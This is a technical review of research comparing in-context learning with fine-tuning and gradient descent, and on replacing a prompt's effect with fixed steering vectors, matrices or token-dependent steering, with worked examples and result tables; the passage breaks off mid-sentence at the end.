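Two more metrics concern attention. The first compares the scores, before the softmax, that the last token gives to the question's own tokens. In the smaller model, the prompted scores had a cosine of 0.34 with the original model's scores and 0.44 with the fine-tuned model's. The second compares how prompting and fine-tuning rank the demonstration tokens. The prompting ranking uses the attention on those tokens, and the fine-tuning ranking uses dot products between the test question's query and queries recorded during training. The rank correlation was 0.19 and 0.21 for the two models, against 0 for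 random weights. However, both rankings come from comparing the same text using much the same pretrained matrices, so some agreement is likely even if prompting doesn't resemble training.

Dai and colleagues also borrowed momentum from optimization, adding a moving average of past values to the attention output. In models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy on six prompting tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count this as further support for the analogy between prompting and gradient descent. But the added term favors recent tokens, and they acknowledge that other researchers had already found this helpful for language modeling, so the gain is weak evidence for the analogy.

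### The same scores from untrained models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the smaller model and found a flaw in the second metric. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length one before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

To see why, let z be the original output, and let r and r′ be two random changes that are orthogonal to z and to each other. Suppose each has a squared length of 3‖z‖². Then z + r has length 2‖z‖, and the change after scaling is

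(z + r) / 2‖z‖ − z / ‖z‖ = (r − z) / 2‖z‖

The other change becomes (r′ − z) / 2‖z‖. Both changes now contain −z. The dot product of r − z and r′ − z is ‖z‖², and each has length 2‖z‖, so their cosine is 1/4, when it would be 0 without the scaling. Two unrelated changes can therefore score higher than the averages Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average for the real model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

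They also corrected the attention-score metric to compare changes in the scores instead of the scores themselves. The original metric partly measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model, which depends on the learning rate.

Next they ran the corrected metrics on models with random weights. An untrained model can't learn a task from its prompt, so any similarity it shows must have some other source. These are averages over the five tasks for which they report this comparison:

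| Model | Cosine of changes in attention output | Cosine of changes in attention scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights, but pretrained embeddings and normalization | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, the pretrained model did no better than the untrained ones. This greatly weakens the original result, because whatever produces the similarity doesn't require in-context learning. The similarity may arise because both changes come from passing the same demonstrations through the same matrices. Deutch and colleagues say more broadly that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, but that isn't true of the attention scores. On SST5 the pretrained model reached 0.31 and the fully random one 0.05, though the random one was slightly ahead on MR and CB.

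They also point out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on earlier layers, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning, a layer's update also depends on all later layers because the gradient is computed backward from the final prediction. They therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning in which a layer's update doesn't depend on later layers. It converts each layer's hidden state directly into a next-token prediction, using the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix, and updates that layer's weights to improve the prediction.

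The variant that respects the order of layers raised the average cosine similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores, although both fell on AGNews. It also produces much larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that these caused the improvement. They used one model and didn't tune the learning rate separately. The result suggests that respecting layer order may help, but even the improved similarities are low.

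Deutch and colleagues note that researchers use "gradient descent" for two different things. In the regression experiments, the transformer appears to update a small linear model that it represents internally. Dai and colleagues instead compare prompting with updates to the transformer's own weights. The tests above are evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim, but not against the weaker claim about the regression experiments.

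### Order sensitivity and LLaMA-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, similarly distinguish what some transformer could do with suitable weights from what models pretrained on ordinary text actually do. They argue that the weights used in the constructions are very different from real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, while the share of near-zero entries in the real matrices is much lower.

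This argument is weaker than it looks, because a real model could carry out the constructed algorithm without having sparse matrices. If we rotate the hidden states and adjust the matrices to match, a linear attention layer computes the same thing but the zeros disappear. Shen and colleagues also tracked GPT-J during pretraining and found that its accuracy on AGNews prompts stayed about the same while its weights kept changing. This does show that an explanation of in-context learning can't depend on one exact set of weights.

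Shen and colleagues' argument from order is better. If prompting is equivalent to some training algorithm, then reordering the demonstrations must affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when they gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders, the output probabilities varied more with prompting than with any kind of training they tried.

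Deutch and colleagues reply that order also matters for training when the demonstrations are used one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues had tested two such methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and still found prompting much more sensitive to order. But the sensitivity of sequential training depends on its step size, since very small steps give nearly the same result in any order. The argument from order sensitivity therefore rules out an exact match with whole-batch gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every sequential method.

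For their main comparison, Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with one to eight demonstrations from each of four datasets, and fine-tuned it on the labels of the same demonstrations for 200 passes at four learning rates. They also tried changing only the value matrix of a single layer, in case the model contained a smaller learner there. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens the prompted and fine-tuned models shared. This overlap was lower than the overlap between two prompts that gave the same demonstrations in different orders.

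Comparing prompts with each other gives a useful ceiling for the overlap between prompting and fine-tuning. But Shen and colleagues also found little overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned models when they varied the learning rate and amount of training. So a low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning may mostly reflect how variable fine-tuning is.

Fine-tuning also worked badly with so few examples:

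| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

(The last CB figure is puzzling, because Deutch and colleagues list only 250 training examples for that dataset.) SST-2 and RTE have two possible answers each, so the models trained on eight examples did no better than guessing. Their outputs are unlikely to resemble those of a model that can do the task. The comparison shows that a prompt can get much more out of eight examples than this kind of training can, which is strong evidence against a practical equivalence. It doesn't show whether prompting resembles successful fine-tuning.

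### What a similarity score can establish

A cosine well above chance shows that two changes share a component, but not where that component comes from. Suppose prompting changes a hidden state by (3, 1, 0) and fine-tuning changes it by (3, 0, 1). Their cosine is 9/10. But the first coordinate might just make the model answer with a label such as "Positive" or "Negative" instead of continuing the review, which any demonstrations in that format would do. If the other two coordinates represent what each method learned about telling good reviews from bad ones, the methods learned nothing in common about that task.

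For this reason, random vectors are too weak a baseline. The untrained models used by Deutch and colleagues control for similarity that comes from the architecture. One could control for format by comparing the prompted change with the change from fine-tuning on a different task that uses the same labels, or on the same texts with shuffled labels. If the cosine similarity stays the same, it does not depend on the task.

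Low scores also need a baseline, such as the cosine between two fine-tuning runs on different examples of the same task. If that baseline is 0.9, a cosine of 0.19 between prompting and fine-tuning is low, but if it is 0.2, then 0.19 is about as high as one could hope for.

Even with good baselines, a similarity score can't show whether two changes have the same effect, because later layers may ignore most of the directions in which two states differ, or depend heavily on a small difference.

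### Hidden states after training on the same demonstrations

More recent work has compared prompting with fine-tuning to convergence in newer models. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) used Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with one to four billion parameters. It compared the attention outputs of prompted and fine-tuned models at the answer tokens for 100 test questions from each of several datasets. The outputs were fairly similar near the first and last layers, but much less so in the middle.

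Here they compared whole outputs instead of changes. Both models started from the same weights and read the same question, which should make their outputs more alike, so a low similarity is harder to dismiss than a low cosine between two changes.

To find out whether the difference matters, Mishra and colleagues trained a model without demonstrations to reproduce the attention outputs of the prompted model. Some models then received ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers as well. All the methods used the same examples, and all the training used low-rank changes to the attention matrices. With four examples, Qwen3-4B-Base had these accuracies:

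| Task | Prompted | Fine-tuned on answers | Trained to match prompted outputs | Both kinds of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2, sentiment | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| StrategyQA, true or false | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| SciQ, written science answers | 37.5% | 35.0% | 6.9% | 40.8% |

The first two rows suggest that low-rank weight changes can reproduce most of the demonstrations' effect, but that training on four answers doesn't produce those changes. SciQ is a clear exception, since imitating the prompted outputs nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer in the required form. The prompted model's confidence was also more accurate. On SST2, the average gap between the probability it gave its answers and how often they were right was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the model fine-tuned on answers.

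Mishra and colleagues also compared the weight changes, using a score that is 0 when two changes act in entirely different directions and 1 when they act in the same directions. Fine-tuning on answers scored almost 0 against both of the other kinds of training. Models that received both kinds of training averaged 0.39 against those trained only to match prompted outputs. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning practically can't reach the weights their method finds.

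That seems too strong. The models given both kinds of training started from the models they were compared with, so some overlap was inevitable. And since low-rank training usually starts from random directions, two ordinary fine-tuning runs might also score close to 0. Without comparing two such runs, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the method.

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by looking at how hidden states cluster when a model answers a set of questions, rather than by comparing directions. With demonstrations in the prompt, the states in the first half of the network formed a hierarchy organized by the meaning of the questions. After fine-tuning, the states in the second half formed clusters that matched the answers more clearly than with prompting.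 In both cases the organization changed sharply around the middle of the network.

### What the two methods learn from the same data

Differences in hidden states would matter less if prompting and fine-tuning led to the same answers. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies of this question gave mixed results because they didn't treat the two methods equally. Some gave the methods different numbers of examples, and others fine-tuned for as little as one pass through the training data.

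Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages, each defined by a grammar that generates strings of tokens, rather than natural language. The 18 models had 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model the same strings either in the prompt or as training data, with no instructions. To measure learning, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single error. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

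With enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning. Prompting scores varied much more. With up to 32 examples, they averaged from 0.59 for Llama-3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral models. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning did better in most models, although prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Prompting also depended more on the choice of tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it did worst when the language used tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same.

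Ghosh and colleagues then changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the new languages without further training. Both methods performed about equally, doing well only on the language closest to the original. This is weaker evidence of their similarity than it seems, because a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly wouldn't be expected to accept strings that follow different rules.

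Ghosh and colleagues also compared the loss on each test string after prompting with the loss after fine-tuning, to see whether the same strings were easy under both methods. The correlation was positive but always below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the methods diverge as the model learns. A simpler explanation for the high correlation at the start is that neither method has changed the model much after one or two examples, so both sets of losses mostly reflect the pretrained model. Subtracting the pretrained model's loss on each string would isolate the change each method produces.

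The clearest difference between prompting and fine-tuning appears when models learn new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented information that it couldn't have seen in pretraining. One dataset, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities. A training sentence might say that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test then gives the description and asks the model which of four names it matches.

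With all the training sentences in the prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, its accuracy was close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data also included a second group of celebrities whose names sometimes came after the description. The fine-tuned model always chose a name it had seen after a description, regardless of the question.

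The differences between prompting and fine-tuning were smaller on other datasets. Lampinen and colleagues built one around 110 categories of animals and objects, using invented words for the categories and their properties. Prompting was better at reversing statements and at combining two facts to infer a third, even though the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. But fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the data were also evidence for the answer. Both methods did poorly on categories about which the data contained only one fact. In a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning did better than prompting on some tests, including the one that required combining facts.

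Fine-tuning worked much better when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what follows from the documents and added these inferences to the training data. In many cases, fine-tuning then did better than prompting. So weights can store the reversed facts, but the model doesn't learn them from training on the original sentences alone.

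## Replacing a context with one fixed vector or matrix

The shop from the introduction can permanently delete "Answer politely." only if a single vector or weight change can replace its effect at every token of every reply. Whether such a change exists depends on how much the context shift, λ(x)(c(x) − A(x)), varies from token to token.

### Conditions for an exact replacement

Adding a vector v to the attention output reproduces the context's effect at a query token x if v equals the shift at x. A single v is therefore exact only if the shift is the same at every query token. The gate, the context average and A(x) can all change with x. The shift stays constant if none of them changes or if their changes cancel.

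For a matrix, take the simplified block without skip connections again, and write δ(x) for the shift. A fixed change M to the MLP matrix W must satisfy

MA(x) = Wδ(x)

at every query token. If W is invertible, we can multiply both sides by its inverse:

δ(x) = W⁻¹MA(x)

So the shift must be a linear function of A(x). Conversely, if δ(x) = BA(x) for some fixed matrix B, then M = WB works for every x. In real models W usually has more rows than columns, but the conclusion still holds if its columns are linearly independent.

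This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because the rest of the MLP can give the same output for different inputs. For instance, max(0, ·) returns 0 for every negative number. Dherin and colleagues still require the inputs to match, because finding every weight change that preserves the output is intractable.

A vector and a matrix can succeed together where each fails alone. Suppose the gate is 3/4 and the context average is (0,2) for every query, so that tokens differ only in A(x). The shift is then

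δ(x) = (0, 1.5) − 0.75A(x)

When W is the identity, the matrix −0.75I and the vector (0, 1.5) together reproduce the context's effect at every token. The vector alone leaves out the term −0.75A(x), and the matrix alone can't in general supply the constant part because it maps the zero vector to zero.

A fixed change to W can fail to reproduce a context's effect even with linear attention, where the shift is a fixed matrix times the query. Dherin and colleagues show that the token-patch is then the product of W, the context's fixed matrix, and a third matrix that turns A(x) into the query. Every context has its own fixed change to W only if one matrix turns every A(x) into the matching query. In their regression construction, the identity matrix works because A(x) and the query are the same vector. In an ordinary model, such a matrix may not exist, because A(x) mixes the values of all the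 remaining tokens while the query comes from the state of x alone.

### Queries that no fixed patch can serve

The one-head example had a context token with key (1,0) and value (0,2), and a query token with key (0,0) and value (1,0). Now take three query tokens that differ only in their queries, each attending only to itself and the context:

| Query | Gate | A(x) | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
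| (ln 3, 0) | 3/4 | (1, 0) | (−0.75, 1.5) |
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 1) |
| (−ln 3, 0) | 1/4 | (1, 0) | (−0.25, 0.5) |

Since A(x) is the same in all three cases, a fixed matrix can't supply three different shifts, and adding a fixed vector doesn't help.

The constant with the smallest total squared error is the average shift, (−0.5, 1). It is exact for the query (0, 0), but it is two thirds of the required shift for (ln 3, 0) and twice the required shift for (−ln 3, 0). In that last case, the error is as large as if we had added nothing.

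These shifts at least point in the same direction. That changes if we add a second context token, with key (−1,0) and value (3,0):

| Query | Gate | Context average | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (ln 3, 0) | 10/13 | (0.3, 1.8) | (−7/13, 18/13) |
| (0, 0) | 2/3 | (1.5, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (−ln 3, 0) | 10/13 | (2.7, 0.2) | (17/13, 2/13) |

The queries (ln 3, 0) and (−ln 3, 0) have the same gate, but the cosine between their shifts is about −0.25. The shifts differ only because each query attends mostly to a different context token, which changes the context average. The average of the three shifts is about (0.37, 0.74). For the query (ln 3, 0), adding this average raises the first coordinate, whereas the context would have lowered it.

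According to Heyman and Vandeputte, a prompt's effect reduces to constant steering if it lies along a single direction and has the same strength at every token position. The example with one context token violates the second condition, and the example with two violates both. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the strength varies significantly across positions in real models.

With skip connections, tokens with different queries usually give the MLP different inputs, so a single matrix may be able to correct each token differently. If the tokens' MLP inputs are linearly independent, some matrix supplies all the required corrections exactly, whatever the shifts are. In a model of width d, this can hold for up to d tokens, so a perfect fit to that many tokens is no evidence that the matrix will work on others.

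The residual stream still needs a separate correction, which is the vector added to b′. If that vector is fixed, the patch matches both the MLP's input and the residual stream only when the shift is constant.

### Distance from the context

The shift a token needs can depend on its position in the text, even when its query is the same. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys through angles proportional to their positions, so the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. In the example with one context token, suppose the distance rotates the query (ln 3, 0) by an angle θ relative to the context token's key. The score is then ln 3 × cos θ, and the gate is 3/4 at 0°, 1/2 at 90° and 1/4 at 180°, the same three gates as in the table above. Real models rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so the effect of distance is less regular.

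The gate also shrinks as the text gets longer, unless the scores change. If the n remaining tokens all have the key (0,0), the gate for the query (ln 3, 0) is 3/(3 + n), which is 0.75 when n = 1 and 0.03 when n = 97. A vector measured at the start of the reply, when n = 1, would therefore be 25 times too strong by n = 97.

A trained model can counteract this dilution fairly easily because attention weights are exponential in the scores. If the context token's score for the later query were 5.7 instead of 1.1, the gate would return to about 0.75. So the algebra implies only that the strength of an instruction's effect depends on the scores and length of everything that follows it, not that the effect fades. Some models, including Gemma 3, limit most of their attention layers to a window of recent tokens. Once the context has left the window, its gate in those layers is zero.

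A context can keep influencing the reply after its gate has fallen, because new tokens attend to earlier ones whose states the context has already changed. A patch applied at every token can also change those earlier states. But constant steering adds the full vector at any distance from the context, and a fixed matrix can adjust for distance only if its input carries information about position.

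### Fitting one matrix to many queries

If no fixed matrix is exact, we can still look for the one with the smallest error. Dherin and colleagues choose a calibration set of K query tokens for a given context and find the static patch M that minimizes

Σ ‖Maₖ − Wδₖ‖²

where aₖ is the attention output without the context at the k-th query and δₖ is the shift there. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the attention outputs as inputs and the required corrections as targets.

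One test of the method used a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. For a fixed context, patches were fitted to 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 calibration queries, and each was tested on 100 other queries. With few calibration queries, the patch fit those queries much better than the new ones. With more of them, the gap narrowed, and the patched model's outputs on new queries approached those of the model with the context.

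Linear regression is a favorable case for a static patch because the correct answer in each context is a linear function of the query's input. If the model solves the task well, the context's effect on its prediction must also be close to linear. An instruction such as "Answer politely." need not have a linear effect on the tokens of a reply.

### Thought vectors and thought matrices

Mazzawi and colleagues apply the same idea to a language model. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they collect n tokens from texts that follow an instruction I, and compute a "thought vector" and a "thought matrix":

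δ(I) = (1/n) Σ δᵢ

Δ(I) = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ) Z⁻¹, where Z = Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ

The vector corrects the residual stream and the matrix corrects the input to the MLP. Both are least-squares solutions, and neither depends on the query token.

They argue that the formula for the vector justifies the common practice of making steering vectors by averaging differences between activations. But the mean is the constant with the smallest squared error for any set of vectors, including vectors that point in opposite directions. The average is a good replacement only if every token's shift is close to one common vector or the later layers are insensitive to the deviations. In the example with one context token, the deviation is half as long as the average at two of the three queries. More data wouldn't remove this deviation, because the query determines it completely.

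The factor Z⁻¹ in the other formula shows why one shouldn't simply average the token-patches. Each token-patch acts only along its own aᵢ, and in a high-dimensional space most other inputs barely overlap with that direction. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions with variance σ², Z is close to nσ²I, and the thought matrix is a scaled sum of the terms Wδᵢaᵢᵀ. Averaging the token-patches would then give a matrix that is too small by a factor of about d, the number of dimensions.

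Mazzawi and colleagues also say that low-rank editing emerges naturally from their formula, because the matrix is a sum of rank-one updates. But any matrix can be written as such a sum, and the rank of this one can be as high as the smaller of n and d.

The solution is unique only if Z is invertible, which requires at least as many tokens as dimensions. Gemma 3 1B, the model they tested, has a width of 1,152. For most tasks they used 5 or 10 short examples and no regularization, so Z was probably not invertible. In that case infinitely many matrices fit the calibration tokens equally well, and the choice among them determines what happens on new text. (For this situation they also suggest adding a small diagonal matrix to Z and approximating the inverse, but their approximation is accurate only when the added matrix is large compared with Z.)

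### How the patches perform on Gemma

The algorithm records the original model's attention outputs in a run with the instruction. It then patches a run without the instruction one layer at a time, fitting each patch to the remaining difference, as in the exact method for whole models. Both runs include the question and the answer, so the comparison covers the same tokens.

Gemma has no constant vector at the end of its MLP, so Mazzawi and colleagues fold the thought vector into the output matrix W_down. The thought vector's effect then varies with the MLP's internal values at each token. They don't test a constant vector alone in any of their experiments.

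| Task | Prompted | Static patch, no prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French words into English, similarity score | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish words into English, similarity score | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Rewriting toxic comments, remaining toxicity | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Rewriting toxic comments, similarity to reference | 68.1% | 62.2% |
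| Looking up a value in a 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The arithmetic result is the clearest, since ten examples were enough for the model to add or multiply new numbers without being told which operation to use. The reported score is somewhat optimistic because it is the best test accuracy over ten fitting steps, measured on 20 test problems at a time.

The other results are more mixed than the paper suggests. Mazzawi and colleagues call performance on translation and capitals "highly comparable" to full prompting, but the patch scored 31 points lower on capitals. The translation scores measure similarity according to a BERT model, not the share of correct answers, and unrelated words may also score fairly high. The tables lack a baseline from the unpatched model without the instruction, which would help interpret these scores. On toxic comments, the patch reduced toxicity from 90.5%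 to about the same level as the prompt did, but its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions.

The dictionary task is the best test of query dependence. The context lists invented keys and values, and each question asks for one of the values. The context average has to change with the question for the model to retrieve the right entry. One vector can't do this, but a matrix can store many key-value pairs if each key produces a sufficiently distinct input.

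The patches worked well on questions with the same wording as the calibration questions, and much worse on rephrased ones:

| Entries | Same wording | Different wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The calibration questions included phrases like "the value of M["key"] is", while the rephrased ones included questions like what M stores under that key. Rewording changes A(x), and the fit determines the matrix's output only for inputs like those in the calibration set. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and suggest better regularization. That might help, but no single matrix will be accurate for all wordings unless the shift is close to a linear function of the input across all of them. They also don't report how the prompted model did on the rephrased questions, so part of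 the drop could come from harder wording.

### Putting the vector into a token

A fixed vector can have a different effect at each query if we put it into a token that later tokens attend to, because each later query has its own attention weight on that token, as it would for a real prompt.

*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) replaces an instruction with one vector in Llama-3.1-8B. It combines the hidden states of the instruction's tokens into that vector, which then replaces a placeholder token's hidden state at layer 2. A hand-made vector for the instruction to name a country's capital gave 85.1% accuracy on the training examples.

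The vector for this task was multiplied by 100,000. Llama normalizes the state before each layer, which cancels the length, but anything later layers add is tiny compared with such a long vector. The placeholder's state therefore probably keeps nearly the same direction through the rest of the network. The construction also depends on the wording of the instruction, how the tokenizer splits it, and the position of the placeholder, so a vector that works in one setup may not work in another.

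Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask when adding a vector to an existing token has the same effect on a later query as appending a prompt token. In their construction, the steered token gets as much attention as the original token and the prompt token would get together, and its value is the average of their values, weighted by attention. This is possible at a given query if some change to the token's state changes its attention score but not its value.

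Suppose a later query attends only to an earlier token with key (0,0) and value (1,0), and to a prompt token with key (1,0) and value (0,2). For the query (ln 3, 0), the two tokens' attention weights before normalization are 1 and 3, so the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value of (0.25, 1.5). For the query (0,0), the output with the prompt is (0.5, 1), but the steered token's value is still (0.25, 1.5). The two outputs are equal exactly when the query's first coordinate is ln 3.

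Zhu and Zhu prove the general version, in which the match survives any change in the query that is orthogonal to the differences between the keys of the original token, the steered token and the prompt token, because all three scores then change by the same amount. If keys have d entries, the query can vary freely in d − 1 or d − 2 dimensions, but the one or two excluded directions determine how it divides its attention between the original token and the prompt.

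Outside the matching set, the error is at most proportional to the distance from that set. Each additional prompt token or steered token can add another key difference, which shrinks the set. Steering more tokens with the same vector therefore doesn't necessarily make the match more robust.

They checked these predictions on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, using the model's actual attention computation, including the normalization and positional encoding that the proofs leave out. The error was very small within the matching set and grew as they moved the query away from it. Longer prompts and more steered tokens also tended to produce larger errors. The distance test used artificially perturbed queries, so it doesn't show how far the queries in an ordinary reply stray from the matching set. The proofs also cover a single layer with all other states held fixed, whereas in a full model, steering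 a token changes the states that later layers receive.

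## Steering experiments modelled on the effect of prompts

In general, no fixed vector exactly reproduces a prompt's effect, but a steering method doesn't have to be exact to change a reply in the same way. Several groups have measured the activation shifts that prompts cause and trained steering methods to copy them. Their experiments test how much it matters whether the added vector changes from token to token.

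### How a prompt's effect varies within a reply

Heyman and Vandeputte first have a model write a reply with an instruction in the prompt. They then run the model over that reply with and without the instruction, and subtract one run's hidden states from the other's at each token. They use the same reply for both runs because different words would also change the hidden states. The result at a given layer is the accumulated difference.

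In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter the user and agree with them) strongly shifted the activations of some tokens at layer 16 and barely affected those of others. The strong shifts tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at "branching points", where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. Heyman and Vandeputte illustrate this pattern with two replies and give no statistics for it, but they found similar variation in strength for other traits and models.

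The effect also varied with depth. Layers that contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question alternated with layers that acted on many tokens. For eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work found best for steering was either the last one where the prompt made a large local contribution or the one right after it. This makes sense if a single added vector works best at the depth where the prompt would already have had most of its effect.

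### Letting the strength depend on the token

Constant steering can reproduce a prompt's shifts only if they have the same direction and strength at every token. The measurements rule out equal strength, so Heyman and Vandeputte keep a single direction z but let the strength at each token depend on the token's own state h before steering. Their method changes h to

h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

The method learns w, b and z during training, while α adjusts the overall strength. If w·h + b is 2 for a token at the end of a sentence and −1 for a token in the middle of a word, the method adds 2αz to the former and nothing to the latter.

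This formula resembles the attention gate because an attention score is also a dot product with something computed from h. But the gate also depends on the remaining tokens, and the exact shift λ(x)(c(x) − A(x)) can change direction from token to token, whereas the direction in this formula is the same at every token.

Heyman and Vandeputte apply the formula either in one layer or in all of them, and train it in two ways. State matching minimizes the squared difference between the steered and prompted models' states, in the steered layer and all later ones. Likelihood training makes the prompted model's reply more probable under the steered model, without constraining the states. For the trait tests below, they trained only on replies that were coherent and showed the trait, so the steered model could in principle do better than the average prompted one.

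### Steering toward personality traits

The first benchmark covers three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined five instructions with 20 questions and sampled ten replies to each combination, which gave 1,000 replies before filtering. They tested the steered models on 20 other questions. One language-model judge scored how strongly each reply showed the trait, and another scored its coherence, both from 0 to 100.

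A stronger vector usually produces more of the trait but less coherent text. To compare methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted α until the average coherence was 80, or until it equaled that of the prompted replies. The table gives the trait score at each of these levels, in that order:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, one layer, difference of averages | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
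| Constant, one layer, state matching | 79.3 / 57.4 | 89.0 / 50.1 | 71.6 / 48.8 |
| Token-dependent, one layer, state matching | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| Constant, all layers, state matching | 98.9 / 95.8 | 98.9 / 91.3 | 96.1 / 83.6 |
| Token-dependent, all layers, state matching | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
| Prompting | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

On Llama-3.2-3B at coherence 80, the usual difference-of-averages vector scored 46.1 and the token-dependent method scored 91.1. The two methods differ both in how the vector is obtained and in whether its strength varies. A constant vector trained to match the prompted states scored 79.3, so about 12 points of the 45-point difference come from varying the strength.

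At equal coherence, the single-layer methods still did worse than prompting on every model. With steering in all layers, the token-dependent method beat prompting on all three models and the constant method beat it on two. The difference between the two methods also nearly disappeared. On this benchmark, steering in every layer helped more than varying the strength within one layer.

### Following formatting instructions

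Varying the strength mattered much more on a version of IFEval, a benchmark with instructions such as avoiding commas or answering in a particular language. A script checks whether the reply follows the instruction. With likelihood training, the percentages were:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
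| Constant, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-dependent, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Token-dependent, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Steering with a constant vector in one layer had almost no effect on three of the models. Prompting beat the token-dependent all-layer method on three models, but it beat every steering method on only two.

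Part of prompting's advantage comes from the design of the test. Five of the instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections to write, and a single vector for the whole type can't convey that detail. Without those types, the token-dependent all-layer method beat prompting on three of the four models. On Phi-3-mini, for instance, it scored 78.8% to prompting's 67.6%. Prompting stayed ahead on Gemma-2-9B, 85.4% to 78.1%.

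State matching usually did worse than likelihood training in these experiments. For the token-dependent method in one layer of Phi-3-mini, the score was 29.3% with state matching and 62.8% with likelihood training. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the state-matching error barely decreased during training for several instruction types, which suggests that one direction couldn't reproduce the prompted states. Likelihood training only requires the model to produce the right text, which it often did. Steering can therefore make a model follow an instruction without putting it in the states that the instruction would produce.

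Steering also helped when the instruction was in the prompt. Adding token-dependent steering in one layer raised Phi-3-mini's score from 72.5% to 89.8%, and the other three models improved too, but the outputs became somewhat less coherent.

### Adding concepts to replies

AxBench tests whether a method can work a given concept into a model's replies, using 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models. Language-model judges score each reply from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its fluency and its relevance to the original request. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one is low.

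On Gemma-2-2B, token-dependent steering in all layers scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731. On Gemma-2-9B, steering scored 1.120 and prompting 1.075. The smaller model's steered replies expressed the concept more strongly than its prompted replies (1.064 against 0.719) but were less relevant to the request (1.427 against 1.760). In the shop example from the introduction, the steered reply would be more polite but have less to do with the parcel.

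Varying the steering strength by token did not always help. With state matching in one layer of the 9B model, the constant vector scored 0.903 and the token-dependent vector scored 0.900. A stronger model wrote the training replies for this benchmark, so the steered models learned from text they might not have produced when prompted.

### How close steering comes to the prompted states

To measure how faithfully a method copies a prompt, Heyman and Vandeputte compare the two shifts with this ratio:

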